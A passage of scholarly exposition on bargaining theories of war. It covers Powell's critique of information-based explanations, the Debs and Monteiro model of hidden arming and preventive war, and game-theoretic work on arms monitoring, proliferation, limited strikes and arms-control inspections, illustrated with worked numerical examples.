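The first of Powell's two objections to explaining war by hidden information concerns long wars. If states fight because they misjudge each other, the fighting should correct their mistakes, and they should then settle. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell quotes Fearon's observation that after a few years both sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's strength, tactics and resolve quite well.

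This objection is weaker for wars between states. By Powell's own figures, the 78 such wars fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only 13 lasted three years or more. Secret arming may also answer the objection, since states that keep building new forces can create new uncertainty about their strength. That would not explain a long insurgency in which both sides already know each other well.

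Powell's second objection is that the standard models imply too much appeasement. In the example at the start of this section, if A knows that B is strong, it offers 0.63 and keeps 0.37, because war would leave it with 0.27. A would accept any demand up to what B could expect from war, because a peaceful settlement saves what war would destroy and A keeps the savings. A fully informed state in such a model therefore never decides that its rival is too dangerous to satisfy.

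Powell thinks Britain decided this in 1939. British leaders had been unsure in the preceding years what Hitler wanted. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought this might be the first step in an eastward expansion but that one should not jump to conclusions. Britain and France made increasingly large concessions, as a state might to find out how little its rival will accept. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the British became more confident about his aims and less willing to satisfy them. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

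One reply is that it was Hitler who misjudged his rival. Powell takes this seriously and gives evidence for it. Hitler ordered an attack on Poland for 26 August 1939 but cancelled it within hours, after hearing that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. He told a general that he needed more time for negotiations. On 31 August, the day before the invasion, he still expected Britain and France to stay out.

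Powell accepts that this uncertainty may explain the war's timing. Hitler had expected Germany's relative strength to peak between 1943 and 1945, and Powell doubts that he would have forced a crisis over Poland in 1939 if he had known that Britain would fight. But Powell argues that Hitler would still have fought Britain eventually. In the summer of 1940, Hitler launched an air offensive and prepared an invasion because Britain had repeatedly refused to settle. By then, however, Germany had defeated France and was already at war with Britain, so Hitler's choice is weaker evidence of what he would have done in peacetime against an alliance that he knew would fight. Powell himself describes the claim that full information would not have prevented the war as a judgment about a counterfactual.

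The case also shows how the two problems can operate together. Powell says that hidden information is essential to explaining the 1930s. In his account, Britain at first did not know what kind of rival Germany was, and war became more likely as Britain learned that Germany was a rival it would rather fight than accommodate. That account leaves out why Britain would rather fight, which a commitment problem could explain, such as the large and rapid shifts in power that Powell's own condition describes. Territory in the East would have made Germany stronger, and Hitler could not have bound himself to stop there.

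Powell concedes that most cases probably contain some private information, including those where commitment is the main problem. This makes the two accounts hard to separate. He notes that when bargainers have private information, almost any behaviour is consistent with some equilibrium, so theory alone can rarely rule out an informational explanation. Correlations do not show which account is right either. Gibilisco and colleagues point out that if states choose whether to acquire secret information, such information can be more common where war is less likely, even if secrets cause wars.

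## When a rival's arming can be hidden

A state may know its rival's strength and aims but not whether the rival has started to arm. In Debs and Monteiro's model, published in *International Organization*, this is the only thing one side can't see. The model also contains a commitment problem, because a state that becomes stronger can't promise to forgo what its new strength would win.

Two states, a target and a deterrer, divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The target first decides whether to pay for weapons that will be ready next year. If it arms, monitors alert the deterrer with probability *p*. They never give false alarms. The deterrer then either attacks, which stops any arming, or offers the target a share of this year's prize. Next year the deterrer sees whether the target has the weapons and makes another offer. The target can accept each offer or fight.

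In an invented example, a war today would be worth 0.6 to the deterrer and 0.2 to the target, and would destroy the remaining 0.2. The weapons cost 0.09 and would make war worth 0.7 to the target. Both states value next year's income at 90% of this year's.

The deterrer never offers more than the target could get by fighting. The target therefore gets 0.2 this year, and next year it gets 0.7 if it has the weapons and 0.2 if it doesn't. Before subtracting what the target spends on them, the weapons are worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to it today, and the deterrer would lose the same amount. A preventive war would give the deterrer 0.6 this year instead of 0.8, a loss of 0.2.

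### Why full visibility brings peace

If monitors always notice arming, the deterrer knows what the target has done before it responds. Attacking would give it 0.6 this year and 0.8 next year, worth 1.32 in all, while accepting the target's arming would give it 0.8 this year and 0.3 next year, worth 1.07. It would therefore attack, and the target would have paid 0.09 for weapons it never received. The target can work this out in advance, so it does not arm and the deterrer has no reason to fight.

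Suppose the weapons would raise the target's value of war to only 0.4. They would then be worth 0.18 to the target, and the deterrer would not fight to stop them, because war costs 0.2. The target arms because 0.18 is more than 0.09, and the two states stay at peace.

The threat of war deters large shifts in power, and small shifts are not worth a war. This gives Debs and Monteiro's theorem that a state's decision to arm can lead to war only if the state has some chance of hiding it.

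The theorem concerns war, and a commitment problem can still cause costly arming when nothing is hidden. When the weapons are worth 0.18, both states would gain if the deterrer gave the target 0.13 to stay unarmed. The target would get more than the 0.09 it gains from arming, and the deterrer would give up less than the 0.18 it loses if the target arms. But the deterrer makes its offers after the target has decided whether to arm, and by then the deterrer has no reason to give the 0.13, so the target arms.

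The threat of war also works only if weapons take time to build. Kocher explains in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that a state that decides to build nuclear weapons may need many years to produce them, which gives a stronger rival time to strike. If a weapon were ready before the rival could respond, detecting it would not help the rival stop it. Chadefaux (2011) observes in *Bargaining over power* that states sometimes abandon arms programmes to avoid preventive wars.

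Kocher thinks this reasoning should ease fears that the United States will fight a preventive war against China. He considers only one large shift plausible, a Chinese navy that could project power globally. Such a navy would take decades to yield benefits and would be easy to see, so he expects that the United States could deter China from building it. This assumes the United States would rather fight a nuclear-armed China than accept the navy. If the United States would rather accept it, the model implies that China builds the navy and the United States lets it, so there is still no preventive war, but there may be an expensive naval race.

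### How often states choose large shifts

The theorem does not cover shifts caused by economic growth, which threats cannot deter. Monteiro and Debs (2018) call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare" in *An Economic Theory of War*, citing their 2014 article. Kocher gives the example of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Both economies grew quickly relative to the American one, but neither country built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never considered their growth a security threat.

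Even if sudden shifts in power usually come from military decisions, slow economic growth may still be dangerous because it can add up over decades. In Powell's model, a shift that arrives in several steps can cause war even when no single step would. The shifts that happened are also an incomplete guide to the ones that states considered. If the theorem is right, threats have prevented some of the largest visible shifts.

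### When monitors can miss it

Suppose the deterrer attacks only when monitors report arming. A target that arms then has a 1 − *p* chance of getting its weapons. It stays unarmed if this chance, multiplied by what the weapons are worth, is no more than their cost. Let *G* be the discounted gain from arming, 0.45 in the example, and *k* the cost of arming. Peace without arming then requires

(1 − *p*)*G* ≤ *k*.

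With *k* at 0.09, monitors must catch at least 80% of attempts.

Whether monitors are good enough can depend on how long a weapon takes to build. Monitors with a 20% chance each month of noticing a secret programme have a 79% chance of noticing it within seven months and an 83% chance within eight. If the deterrer can strike as soon as it learns of the programme, these monitors could deter a rival from building a weapon that takes eight months, but not one that takes seven.

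Below 80%, each state must keep the other unsure what it will do, though neither has to choose at random. If the target never armed, the deterrer would not attack without evidence, so the target could gain by arming. If the target always armed, the deterrer would attack even without evidence, and the weapons would be wasted.

When monitors report nothing, the deterrer is willing both to attack and to wait only if the two are worth the same. Let *C* be the cost of a preventive war, 0.2 in the example. An attack prevents a loss of 0.45 if the target is arming, so it is worth 0.2 when the chance of arming is 0.2/0.45, or 44%. The target must arm just often enough to keep the deterrer's suspicion at that level after a quiet report. This gives the probability that the target arms:

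*q* = 1 / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*G*/*C*].

The target is willing to vary its behaviour only if arming and not arming are worth the same to it. This determines *r*, the probability that the deterrer keeps the peace after a quiet report:

*r* = *k* / [(1 − *p*)*G*].

If monitors catch half of all attempts, *q* is 8/13, or 62%, and *r* is 40%. In 1,300 such encounters, the target arms in 800, and monitors catch 400 of these, which all end in war. In the 900 quiet cases that remain, 400 targets are secretly arming and 500 are not. The deterrer attacks in 60% of the quiet cases, so it fights 240 states that are arming and 300 that are not. This makes 940 wars in total, a rate of 72%, and 300 of them (32%) are mistaken.

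| Chance that monitors notice arming | Target arms | War | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 80% | 56% |
| 50% | 62% | 72% | 32% |
| 70% | 73% | 67% | 14% |
| 79% | 79% | 64% | 2% |
| 80% or more | 0% | 0% | none |

In their appendix, Debs and Monteiro prove that better detection makes war possible in fewer circumstances. Where war remains possible, it becomes less likely, and a smaller share of wars are mistaken. They make no claim about arming, but their formula implies that the target arms more often as detection improves, until detection is good enough to prevent arming altogether. Arming increases because a report of no arming is stronger evidence when it comes from better monitors. If the target armed only as often as before, the deterrer would stop attacking after such reports, which would give the target a reason to arm more.

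A rise in arming is therefore not a sign that better monitoring has made war more likely. But the target spends on extra weapons exactly what the two states save by fighting less, so the average cost of weapons and war together is 0.2 in each of the first four rows of the table. The deterrer bears all of this cost, so it gains nothing as detection improves from 0% to 79%, then gains 0.2 when detection reaches 80%.

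The target doesn't gain from secrecy either. It expects 0.2 in each year, net of what it pays for weapons, the same as if it could hide nothing. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019) found a stronger result in a related model in which one state may be building a nuclear bomb and the other keeps the accuracy of its intelligence secret. Better technology for disrupting that intelligence makes the suspected state worse off, and therefore more likely to allow inspections.

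### Cheaper weapons and cheaper wars

In the formulas for *q* and *r*, the cost of weapons affects how often the deterrer attacks but not how often the target arms. If monitors catch half of all attempts to arm and the cost of weapons falls from 0.09 to 0.045, the target still arms 62% of the time, but the deterrer keeps the peace after only 20% of quiet reports, and the probability of war rises from 72% to 86%. Cheaper weapons also raise the detection rate needed for peace from 80% to 90%.

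If weapons kept their original price but preventive war cost the deterrer 0.1 instead of 0.2, it would be willing to attack when it saw only a 22% chance that the target had armed. The target would arm 36% of the time, and the probability of war would fall from 72% to 67%, but 57% of those wars would be mistaken, compared with 32% before. War would also be worth fighting over smaller shifts in power, so it would be possible in more disputes.

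This helps explain why powerful states may attack much weaker ones on ambiguous evidence. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, draws another reason from Powell's condition. For a given shift in power and a given saving from peace, war is more likely if the rising state starts out weak, because it has little current income to give up in compensation for its later strength.

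### Buying peace over many years

In a two-year model, the deterrer cannot reward the target for staying unarmed, so Debs and Monteiro also study a version with no final year. The target can arm in any year until it obtains the weapons or the deterrer attacks. Once obtained, the weapons last forever, but a preventive war stops the target from arming for only the next *N* years.

In this version the deterrer can pay the target to remain unarmed. As long as neither side breaks the deal, the deterrer offers the target more than it could get by fighting. If either side breaks it, both return to the kind of behaviour described above. The deal works only if the target receives enough that arming secretly is not worth the risk, and the deterrer prefers the payments to a war that would make them unnecessary for a while.

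Suppose the weapons would add only 0.05 a year to what the target could get by fighting. Over an endless future, that gain is worth 0.45 today, as before. The weapons still cost 0.09 and a war 0.2, so 80% detection would again be enough for peace without payments. If monitors catch only 20% of attempts to arm, the target must receive at least 0.029 a year to stay unarmed. The deterrer would pay up to 0.038 a year if a preventive war would stop the target from arming for five years, so a deal can hold. If the war would stop it for ten years, the deterrer would pay at most 0.026, which is too little for such a deal to hold.

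In the ten-year case, of the years when the target can arm, it does so in 19%, and war follows in 76%. About 80% of the wars are mistaken. If a preventive war stopped arming for twenty years, the target would arm only 11% of the time, and 88% of the wars would be mistaken. The chance of war in a year when the target can arm would be slightly lower than in the ten-year case. Debs and Monteiro prove that these changes hold in general. When a preventive war stops arming for longer, war is possible in more circumstances and a larger share of wars are mistaken, but war is less likely each time the target can arm.

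Patience does not guarantee a deal, because a more patient target puts a higher value on weapons that last forever and so demands larger payments. If the states in the example valued next year's income at 99% of this year's, peace without payments would require monitors to catch 98% of attempts. For extremely patient states, payments also fail if the yearly gain from arming, multiplied by the chance of going undetected, exceeds the cost of a preventive war divided by *N* + 1.

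Debs finds that the wish to avoid future concessions can also lead to war when nobody is secretly arming. In his model, a strong state bargains twice with a weaker one without knowing how strong the weaker state is or how much it would suffer in war. The strong state is tempted to make a harsh first offer because, if the weak state refuses and loses decisively, it won't have to make a second. The weak state may still refuse, hoping to survive the first battle and get better terms from a tired opponent. Debs uses this to explain the Pacific War between Japan and the United States.

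### When alarms can be false

In Debs and Monteiro's model, monitors can miss arming but never report arming that didn't happen, so every mistaken war begins after monitors report no arming. When false alarms are possible, even good monitors can't eliminate arming in the two-year version. If the target never armed, every alarm would be false, so the deterrer would ignore alarms and the target could arm safely.

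With the original payoffs, suppose monitors catch 90% of attempts to arm but also report arming in 2% of cases where there is none. The target arms about 2% of the time, and the deterrer attacks after 89% of alarms. War happens in only 3% of cases, compared with 64% when monitors catch 79% of attempts and raise no false alarms. But in 56% of these wars, the target had not armed. A small rate of false alarms therefore does little to weaken the case for good monitoring, but an alarm alone is weak evidence that the target has armed.

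American officials wanted verification systems that would give unambiguous evidence of whether the Soviet Union was complying with arms control agreements. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* argues that this can be the wrong standard. Better monitors make an alarm more trustworthy, but they can also deter violations, which makes it less likely that the accused state is guilty.

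Suppose one monitoring system catches 60% of violations, raises false alarms 3% of the time when a rival complies, and leaves a 30% chance that the rival will cheat. An alarm means a 90% chance that the rival has cheated. A better system catches 80% of violations and raises false alarms only 2% of the time. If the better system reduces the chance of cheating to 3%, an alarm means a 55% chance that the rival has cheated. An alarm from the second system is more ambiguous, even though that system makes fewer errors of both kinds and deters more cheating.

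### When visible arming can still lead to war

The theorem also assumes that a preventive war always stops the target from arming. Suppose arming is fully visible but an attack would stop it only 60% of the time. With the original figures, the deterrer would still attack, because a 60% chance of preventing a loss of 0.45 is worth 0.27 and the war costs 0.2. The target would still arm, because a 40% chance of keeping weapons worth 0.45 is worth 0.18 and they cost 0.09. Arming and war would therefore both occur even though nothing is hidden. For these figures, this happens whenever an attack has between a 44% and an 80% chance of success, because the deterrer would not attack at lower odds and the target would not arm at higher odds.

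Limited strikes can create the same problem. In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a nuclear reactor, disabled Syrian air defences with a cyberattack and bombed the site. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram (2020) calls such operations "hassling." They can slow a rival's rise with smaller losses than a war, but he shows that being better at them can leave a state worse off.

In a simplified example, a full war would stop visible arming for certain, so the threat of war deters the target. The deterrer then acquires the ability to launch a limited strike, at a loss of 0.05, that works 70% of the time. Once the target arms, the deterrer prefers the strike, because it expects to lose 0.185 instead of the 0.2 it would lose in a war. The target knows this and arms, since a 30% chance of keeping its weapons is worth 0.135 to it. If the deterrer had been unable to strike, the threat of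 war would still have deterred the target, and the deterrer would have lost nothing.

Schram's own model adds uncertainty about the deterrer. The deterrer can see the rising state's arming, but the rising state doesn't know how good the deterrer is at limited strikes, so it doesn't know how much arming the deterrer will tolerate before striking or going to war. Schram shows that, in a broad class of models, better strike capabilities can backfire in only two ways. They can embolden the rising state by making war a less likely response to a large investment in arms, or they can make the deterrer more predictable, so that it can no longer bluff about its willingness to fight.

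Uncertainty about the deterrer's willingness to fight can cause war even without limited strikes. Suppose the target is sure that the deterrer will see it arming, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the deterrer would fight rather than accept the weapons. Arming costs the target 0.09 and gives it an even chance of gaining 0.45, so it arms openly, and war follows half the time. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of a fight was at least 80%. Making arming visible therefore prevents war only if the target also knows enough about how its rival will respond.

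Limited conflict may also help states learn about each other. In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder study a rising state with private information and argue that limited conflict can prevent larger wars and help potential enemies build trust. Whether the ability to strike makes peace more likely therefore depends partly on how the rising state responds to the danger of a strike. It could use that danger to prove its intentions, or it could conclude that it can arm without risking a full war.

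## Does hidden arming make war an information problem?

Debs and Monteiro argue that a decision to arm can lead to war only when a state might hide it. If so, preventive war looks like an information problem. But it also looks like a commitment problem, because the deterrer in their model attacks out of fear of what an armed target will demand later, and that fear would disappear if the target could make a binding commitment. Which description is better depends partly on how many real cases fit the theorem's assumptions.

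### Testing the theorem's assumptions

The assumption that states choose to become stronger doesn't hold for economic growth. Large and rapid growth may be as rare as Debs and Monteiro think, but slow growth can also lead to preventive war. Suppose the deterrer would lose 0.2 by fighting a war, and the target's rise has three stages, each moving 0.15 from the deterrer to the target. (These figures are invented and ignore discounting.) If growth causes the rise, the target can't stop it, so the deterrer attacks at the start to avoid losing a total of 0.45.

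If the target instead builds each stage openly and can stop at any point, there is no war. With one stage left, the deterrer would allow it, because losing 0.15 is better than fighting. With two left, it would attack, because allowing one would lead to the other, for a total loss of 0.30. The target therefore stops when two stages remain. Expecting this, the deterrer tolerates the first stage. Slow arming gains the target a little without a war, while slow growth of the same size leads to war however closely the deterrer watches.

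Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, argues that rising states often avert an attack by limiting how much stronger they get. In his account, West Germany feared preventive action and reassured France between 1949 and 1955, which encouraged France to accept limited German rearmament. He attributes Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign largely to Egypt's unwillingness, for domestic reasons, to reassure Israel. In his models, reassurance works by reducing the commitment problem, not by revealing private information.

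The theorem also assumes that arming takes long enough for an attack to stop it. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) describes a case where it did not. In the early nineteenth century, European ships brought muskets to New Zealand, and once a ship had landed, nobody could stop the nearest Maori tribe from buying them. Bas and Coe argue that tribes with muskets attacked tribes without them for preventive reasons. Although nobody could foresee the landings, better information would not have removed the motive for preventive war, because a tribe that knew a rival would get muskets next month would have had a reason to attack it this month. Muskets also made conquest easier, so some of these attacks may not have been preventive.

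The deterrer must also be willing to carry out its threat. If it would lose 0.6 in a war with a nuclear-armed target, it would rather accept the new weapons and lose 0.45, as the United States might accept a Chinese navy. The theorem still holds, because there is no preventive war, but the target now arms even though the deterrer can see it.

A state can also know that its rival is arming but learn too late that the rival has succeeded. American leaders knew about the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s but could see little of its progress, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Bas and Coe think the United States held back partly because it expected the Soviets to take much longer, whereas other accounts stress that it was unprepared for war or had moral qualms. The case does not contradict the theorem, since no war followed. But knowing that the Soviets had decided to arm was not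 enough for the United States to stop them, because it also needed to know when they were close to a bomb.

The last assumption is that one side arms and the other strikes. If either side might get a new weapon first, fear of a later war can cause a war now. Bas and Coe's model shows how, and the figures in this example are invented. A and B share income of 1 a year, worth 10 in total, and war costs each of them 0.1 a year from then on. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, so war is worth 5 to A. Over the coming year, there is a 27% chance that only B gets the weapon, which would lower A's probability of winning to 0.2. There is also a 7% chance that only A gets it, which would raise that probability to 0.9, and a 3% chance that both do, which would make it 0.5.

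Suppose B gets the weapon first. If A would have only a 20% chance each year of catching up, B accepts the risk and keeps the peace, which is worth 3 to A. If A would have a 50% chance each year, B attacks to protect its lead, and A's expected payoff is only 1. Waiting today is therefore worth up to 5.2 to A in the first case but at most 4.7 in the second. A attacks today only if it would catch up quickly, because only then would B attack after getting the weapon first.

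Bas and Coe use the Six-Day War of 1967 as an example, since it began before either Israel or Egypt had a deliverable nuclear weapon. They acknowledge that historians dispute whether Israel's nuclear programme helped cause the war. They also argue that such wars become less likely when states are unsure what the next technology will bring.

A defender of the theorem can answer that threats cannot deter anyone from seeking weapons in this model, because weapons arrive by chance. Arming by both sides also does not always lead to war. In Powell's 1993 model, the states stay at peace by responding to each other's build-ups in time.

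### Removing one problem at a time

Where the assumptions hold, the test for what drives instability shows that war can require both hidden arming and a commitment problem. In the example where monitors catch half of all attempts to arm, 940 of 1,300 encounters end in war. There would be no wars if the target knew that monitors would always catch it. There would also be none if the target could commit not to arm, or not to use its weapons to demand more, because the weapons would then be worth nothing to it.

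Enforcement that depends on evidence is a weaker remedy. Suppose a court could fine the target only when monitors caught it arming. If monitors catch half of attempts and the target loses the weapons whenever it is caught, arming is worth 0.135 to it on average (half of 0.45, minus the 0.09 the weapons cost). A fine of 0.27 would therefore be enough to deter it. If monitors caught only 10% of attempts, the fine would have to be 3.15, which is more than the whole prize in both years, and if they caught none, no fine would deter it.

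One of two ways to interpret this result is to treat hidden arming as the cause of war. States can never fully bind themselves to each other, but they differ in how well they can see each other's arming. If better visibility separates the peaceful cases from the wars, this interpretation seems natural. It also fits Debs and Monteiro's emphasis on undetected investments.

On the other reading, visibility matters because it can replace a binding promise. Suppose the truth came out only after the target had chosen whether to arm, and neither side had expected this. The deterrer would attack all 800 targets that had armed and none of the 500 that had not. Correcting its mistakes would therefore reduce the number of wars only from 940 to 800. The remaining 800 disappear only if targets know in advance that arming would be seen, and so do not arm.

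A state that learns of a rival's hidden strength at the last minute can still make an acceptable offer, but a deterrer that learns just as late that its target is arming attacks. This favours the second reading, in which hidden arming exposes a commitment problem that good monitoring can solve. A government may still find the first reading more useful, since it can buy more satellites but can't create a court with power over its rivals.

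### When progress is uncertain

Bas and Coe also study programmes that everyone knows about but that may take many years to succeed. Suppose A has a new weapon and B is trying to get one. Let *λ* be the chance that B succeeds in the coming year, *p*₁₀ A's chance of winning a war while only A has the weapon, and *p*₁₁ its chance once both do. War costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B a year, and *δ* is the discount factor. A attacks if

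*p*₁₀ − *c*A + [*δλ*/(1 − *δ*)] × (*p*₁₀ − *p*₁₁ − *c*A − *c*B) > 1.

The first two terms are what A gets each year from a war. The next part is the value of preventing B from catching up, after allowing for the costs of war. It grows with the chance that B will succeed soon. The 1 on the right is the most that B can concede this year. If *p*₁₀ is 0.8, *p*₁₁ is 0.4, each side's cost is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.9, A attacks only if B's chance of success in the coming year is above about 17%. A large shift in power may therefore not cause a war if it seems far off.

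That chance usually rises as a programme advances. Suppose B has to complete two steps in turn, and each year it has a 35% chance of finishing the step it is on. If A can see B's progress, it waits while B is on the first step, because B can't finish both steps within a year. It attacks once B reaches the second step. If B keeps going, war is certain and B never gets the weapon.

If A can see only whether B has succeeded, it has to estimate B's progress. A puts B's chance of succeeding in the coming year at zero at the start, 12% after one year and 18% after two, when it attacks. By then B has succeeded in 12% of cases. War follows in the other 88%, and in nearly half of these wars B is still on the first step.

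Hiding progress therefore gives B some chance of getting the weapon and lowers the chance of war from 100% to 88%. This favours the commitment account, but it assumes that B continues whatever happens. If B could stop and knew that A saw everything, it would have no reason to continue a programme that A would attack before it was complete. Visibility can therefore deter a state from starting a programme, but it can also provoke an attack if the state will not give the programme up.

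In a later model, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe let one state decide whether to invest in nuclear weapons while another imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. Without a deal, the observer waits until success seems imminent. Depending on chance, the programme then succeeds by surprise, sets off a crisis or provokes a war, which may be mistaken. Bas and Coe warn that efforts to delay a programme or monitor it better may encourage proliferation. This could happen if the observer waits because of a report of slow progress, which gives the programme more time.

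Progress also affects what a state can get for stopping. Bas and Coe find that nonproliferation deals are possible only if there would otherwise be damaging conflict. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. The threat of sanctions can be enough for an early deal, but a late one requires the threat of immediate conflict and more generous terms. A state that expects a generous late deal will refuse an early one and keep building. This supports the commitment account, though the observer's beliefs about the programme still affect which deal is possible.

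### Limited attacks and unknown aims

A declining state may have options short of full war. In *Hassling*, Schram (2021) presents low-level military operations, which academics and others have seen as destabilising, as a way to prevent preventive war. In the example of the two states that share a province, the declining state fought because its rival's chance of winning was about to rise to 0.6. A limited strike that reduced its payoff by 0.2 and held that chance to 0.4 would leave it with up to 6.56, more than the 6.3 it could get from a full war.

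This strike reveals no information but prevents war by making the shift in power smaller, as one would expect if commitment is the problem. Schram showed that the ability to strike can backfire when the other state chooses whether to become stronger, partly because it makes the deterrer too predictable. This gives the information account some support, but in an unexpected way, because uncertainty helps to keep the peace.

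*Hassling as Money Burning* gives another reason why limited conflict might prevent war. If low-level fighting would continue even after a full war, winning would be worth less, so the declining state has less reason to start one. Both sides would like to stop the low-level fighting, but doing so could make a full war worthwhile.

Limited containment, short of war, can also help when the declining state doesn't know what the rising state wants. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) studies this policy. Suppose a hostile rising state can gain 5 by making demands now. If it pretended to be friendly until it was stronger, it would gain 8 from a declining state that trusted it fully, but only 4 from one that kept some containment in place. Containment therefore removes its reason to pretend. A friendly state still cooperates, so the declining state can believe that cooperation is sincere.

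In Yoder's model, these signals are informative enough to avert preventive war even when the shift in power is large. Uncertainty about aims leads to limited competition, even between states with compatible goals. Preventive war happens only when the declining state knows that its rival's goals conflict with its own. Hidden aims therefore explain the costly competition but not the wars, which require a conflict of interest that more information would not remove.

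Schram and Yoder likewise dispute the claim that states often fight mistaken preventive wars against rivals with no hostile intent. In their model, allowing the rising state to make costly gains in power can leave the declining state better off. This does not rule out the mistaken wars in Debs and Monteiro's model, where the deterrer knows that the target would use new weapons to demand more. The deterrer is wrong about whether the target is building them, and the target cannot prove friendly aims because it has none.

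### What observers could look for

If missing information causes a crisis, better detection should calm it. If a commitment problem causes it, clearer evidence that a rival is growing stronger can hasten an attack. Reports that a rival is not arming are a poor test of which explanation is right, because they should reassure a state in either case. Reports that confirm the rival's growing strength are more useful. A state that had underestimated its rival's present strength should respond with a better offer, while a state that fears further growth should become more willing to attack, especially if the rival's arms programme seems close to success.

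Hidden arming makes it harder to tell whether hidden information or a commitment problem explains a case, because the effect of detection can depend on whether a state expects it. A state that expects to be monitored may not start a programme, but a rival may attack if evidence of a programme catches the state by surprise. An observer therefore needs to know when detection improved and whether the state knew about the improvement when it decided whether to arm.

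Bas and Coe report that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most dealings between states seeking the bomb and their potential attackers. This fits the prediction that attacks become more tempting as a programme nears completion. But the finding covers only nuclear weapons, and estimates can matter both because they reveal a coming shift in power and because they are wrong.

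Inspections have not always protected nuclear programmes from attack. Many of the targeted programmes in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under safeguards, meaning that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored them. The attackers may have doubted that the inspectors could see everything, which would make missing information part of the problem. Or they may have believed the inspectors but feared that a peaceful programme would later make it easier to build a bomb. Records of what the attackers thought of the inspections could help separate these explanations.

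## Why states refuse inspections that would reassure rivals

Debs and Monteiro's model takes the chance of detecting arms as given, but a state that is not arming could raise that chance by admitting inspectors, allowing flights over its territory or reporting what its factories make. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that hidden arming cannot explain arms races or preventive wars by itself. They say most models of arming end in arming only because the models leave out deals with enough monitoring to expose cheating. Neither side would have to trust the other under such a deal, and it would not matter whether either wanted conquest. A state whose arming stays hidden has chosen not to allow that monitoring, so an explanation based on hidden arming also has to cover why the state made that choice.

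"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" argues that states refuse inspections because the access that would prove they are not arming can also show a rival how to attack or outcompete them. The paper calls this the transparency–security trade-off. For example, an inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles may also learn where its defences are weak.

### When a deal needs no inspectors

In the model, two states, A and B, divide an income of 1 in every period. B can arm, and A can monitor B. A begins each period either by making B an offer or by taking its costly action, war or counter-arming. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can spend *k* on arming, which succeeds with probability *λ*. Both states learn of a success immediately. If the attempt fails, B can try again in the next period. A detects a failed attempt with probability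 *τ*, which is higher when B is open.

A costly action or a rejected offer ends the game in conflict. New weapons improve B's prospects in a conflict. Openness may worsen B's prospects and improve A's, because A learns things that help it fight.

Without a deal, A offers B as little as B will accept. B arms so that it can demand more, and A either tolerates this or takes its costly action. A may act to prevent the shift in power, and because B's spending on arms leaves less for the two to divide. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed even though A knows that it is arming. B keeps inspectors out only because they would help A in a conflict, since it has no secret programme to protect.

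A deal would save both sides these costs. A gives B a larger share as long as it sees no sign of arming, and stops if it catches B. Let *S* be the surplus, the total that the two sides save through the deal. Let *W* be what B can expect once it is armed, and *P* what it can expect if A catches it. With a discount factor of *δ*, a deal without inspections is possible if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *P*) − *k*.

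The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating. B loses the reward if its weapons arrive, since that reveals the cheating, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *δ* is 0.95, which makes the whole stream of income worth 20. Without a deal, the two states end up in a conflict worth 12 to A and 5 to B, which destroys the remaining 3. With new weapons B could expect 13, which is 8 more than it would get if A caught it. Each attempt to build them costs 0.2 and succeeds 10% of the time, so the temptation to cheat is 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.2 = 0.56. The surplus of 3 that a deal preserves is worth 2.85 after discounting, so B will comply only if cheating carries at least a 19.6% chance of losing it. The 10% chance of success accounts for about half of that, and the chance of detection must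 reach about 11% a period to make up the rest.

This is a low standard. If B kept trying until it either succeeded or got caught, it would succeed about half the time. Its payoff would be 13 if it succeeded and 5 if it got caught, or about 9 on average, and the attempts would together reduce that by about 1. The remaining 8 is what B would get by complying with the most generous deal A would accept.

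The required detection rate rises quickly if B can arm faster. If 20% of B's attempts succeeded and nothing else changed, A would have to detect 33% of them. If the weapons added only 4 to what B could expect, no monitoring would be necessary. Coe and Vaynman infer that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons would need less monitoring than a complete ban, because cheating would change the balance of power less. Monitoring must also be better if both states can arm, because the surplus then has to reward both. If A faced the same temptation as B and the surplus were still 3, each side would have to detect about 33% of the other's attempts.

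### When inspections cannot satisfy both sides

Suppose A's spies and satellites detect only 5% of attempts. A deal then requires B to accept monitoring. If monitoring gave A no advantage in a conflict, B could admit enough inspectors to raise detection to 11%.

Coe and Vaynman show that without a trade-off, some deal is always possible, no matter how quickly B could arm or how slowly A could respond. With perfect monitoring, cheating would leave both sides where they would be without a deal, so A would risk nothing by trying one, and both would save money for as long as it lasted. Monitoring never has to be perfect, because B is better off under the deal.

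If inspections do help A in a conflict, the deal must meet two requirements. The first is the earlier inequality, with the higher rate of detection. *P* is now lower, because A can punish B by attacking while B is still open. The second requirement is that neither side should gain by openly abandoning the deal. Let *V* be what A could get from a conflict while B is open. B's alternative is to expel the inspectors and begin to arm. The two alternatives together must not be worth more than the whole stream of income:

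*V* + [*λW* + (1 − *λ*)*P* − *k*/*δ*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*).

In this formula *P* is still 5, because B has closed itself before any conflict. Expelling the inspectors gives B a 10% chance of 13 and a 90% chance of 5, which is worth about 5.6 after the cost of arming. The deal is therefore safe for B only if *V* is at most about 14.4.

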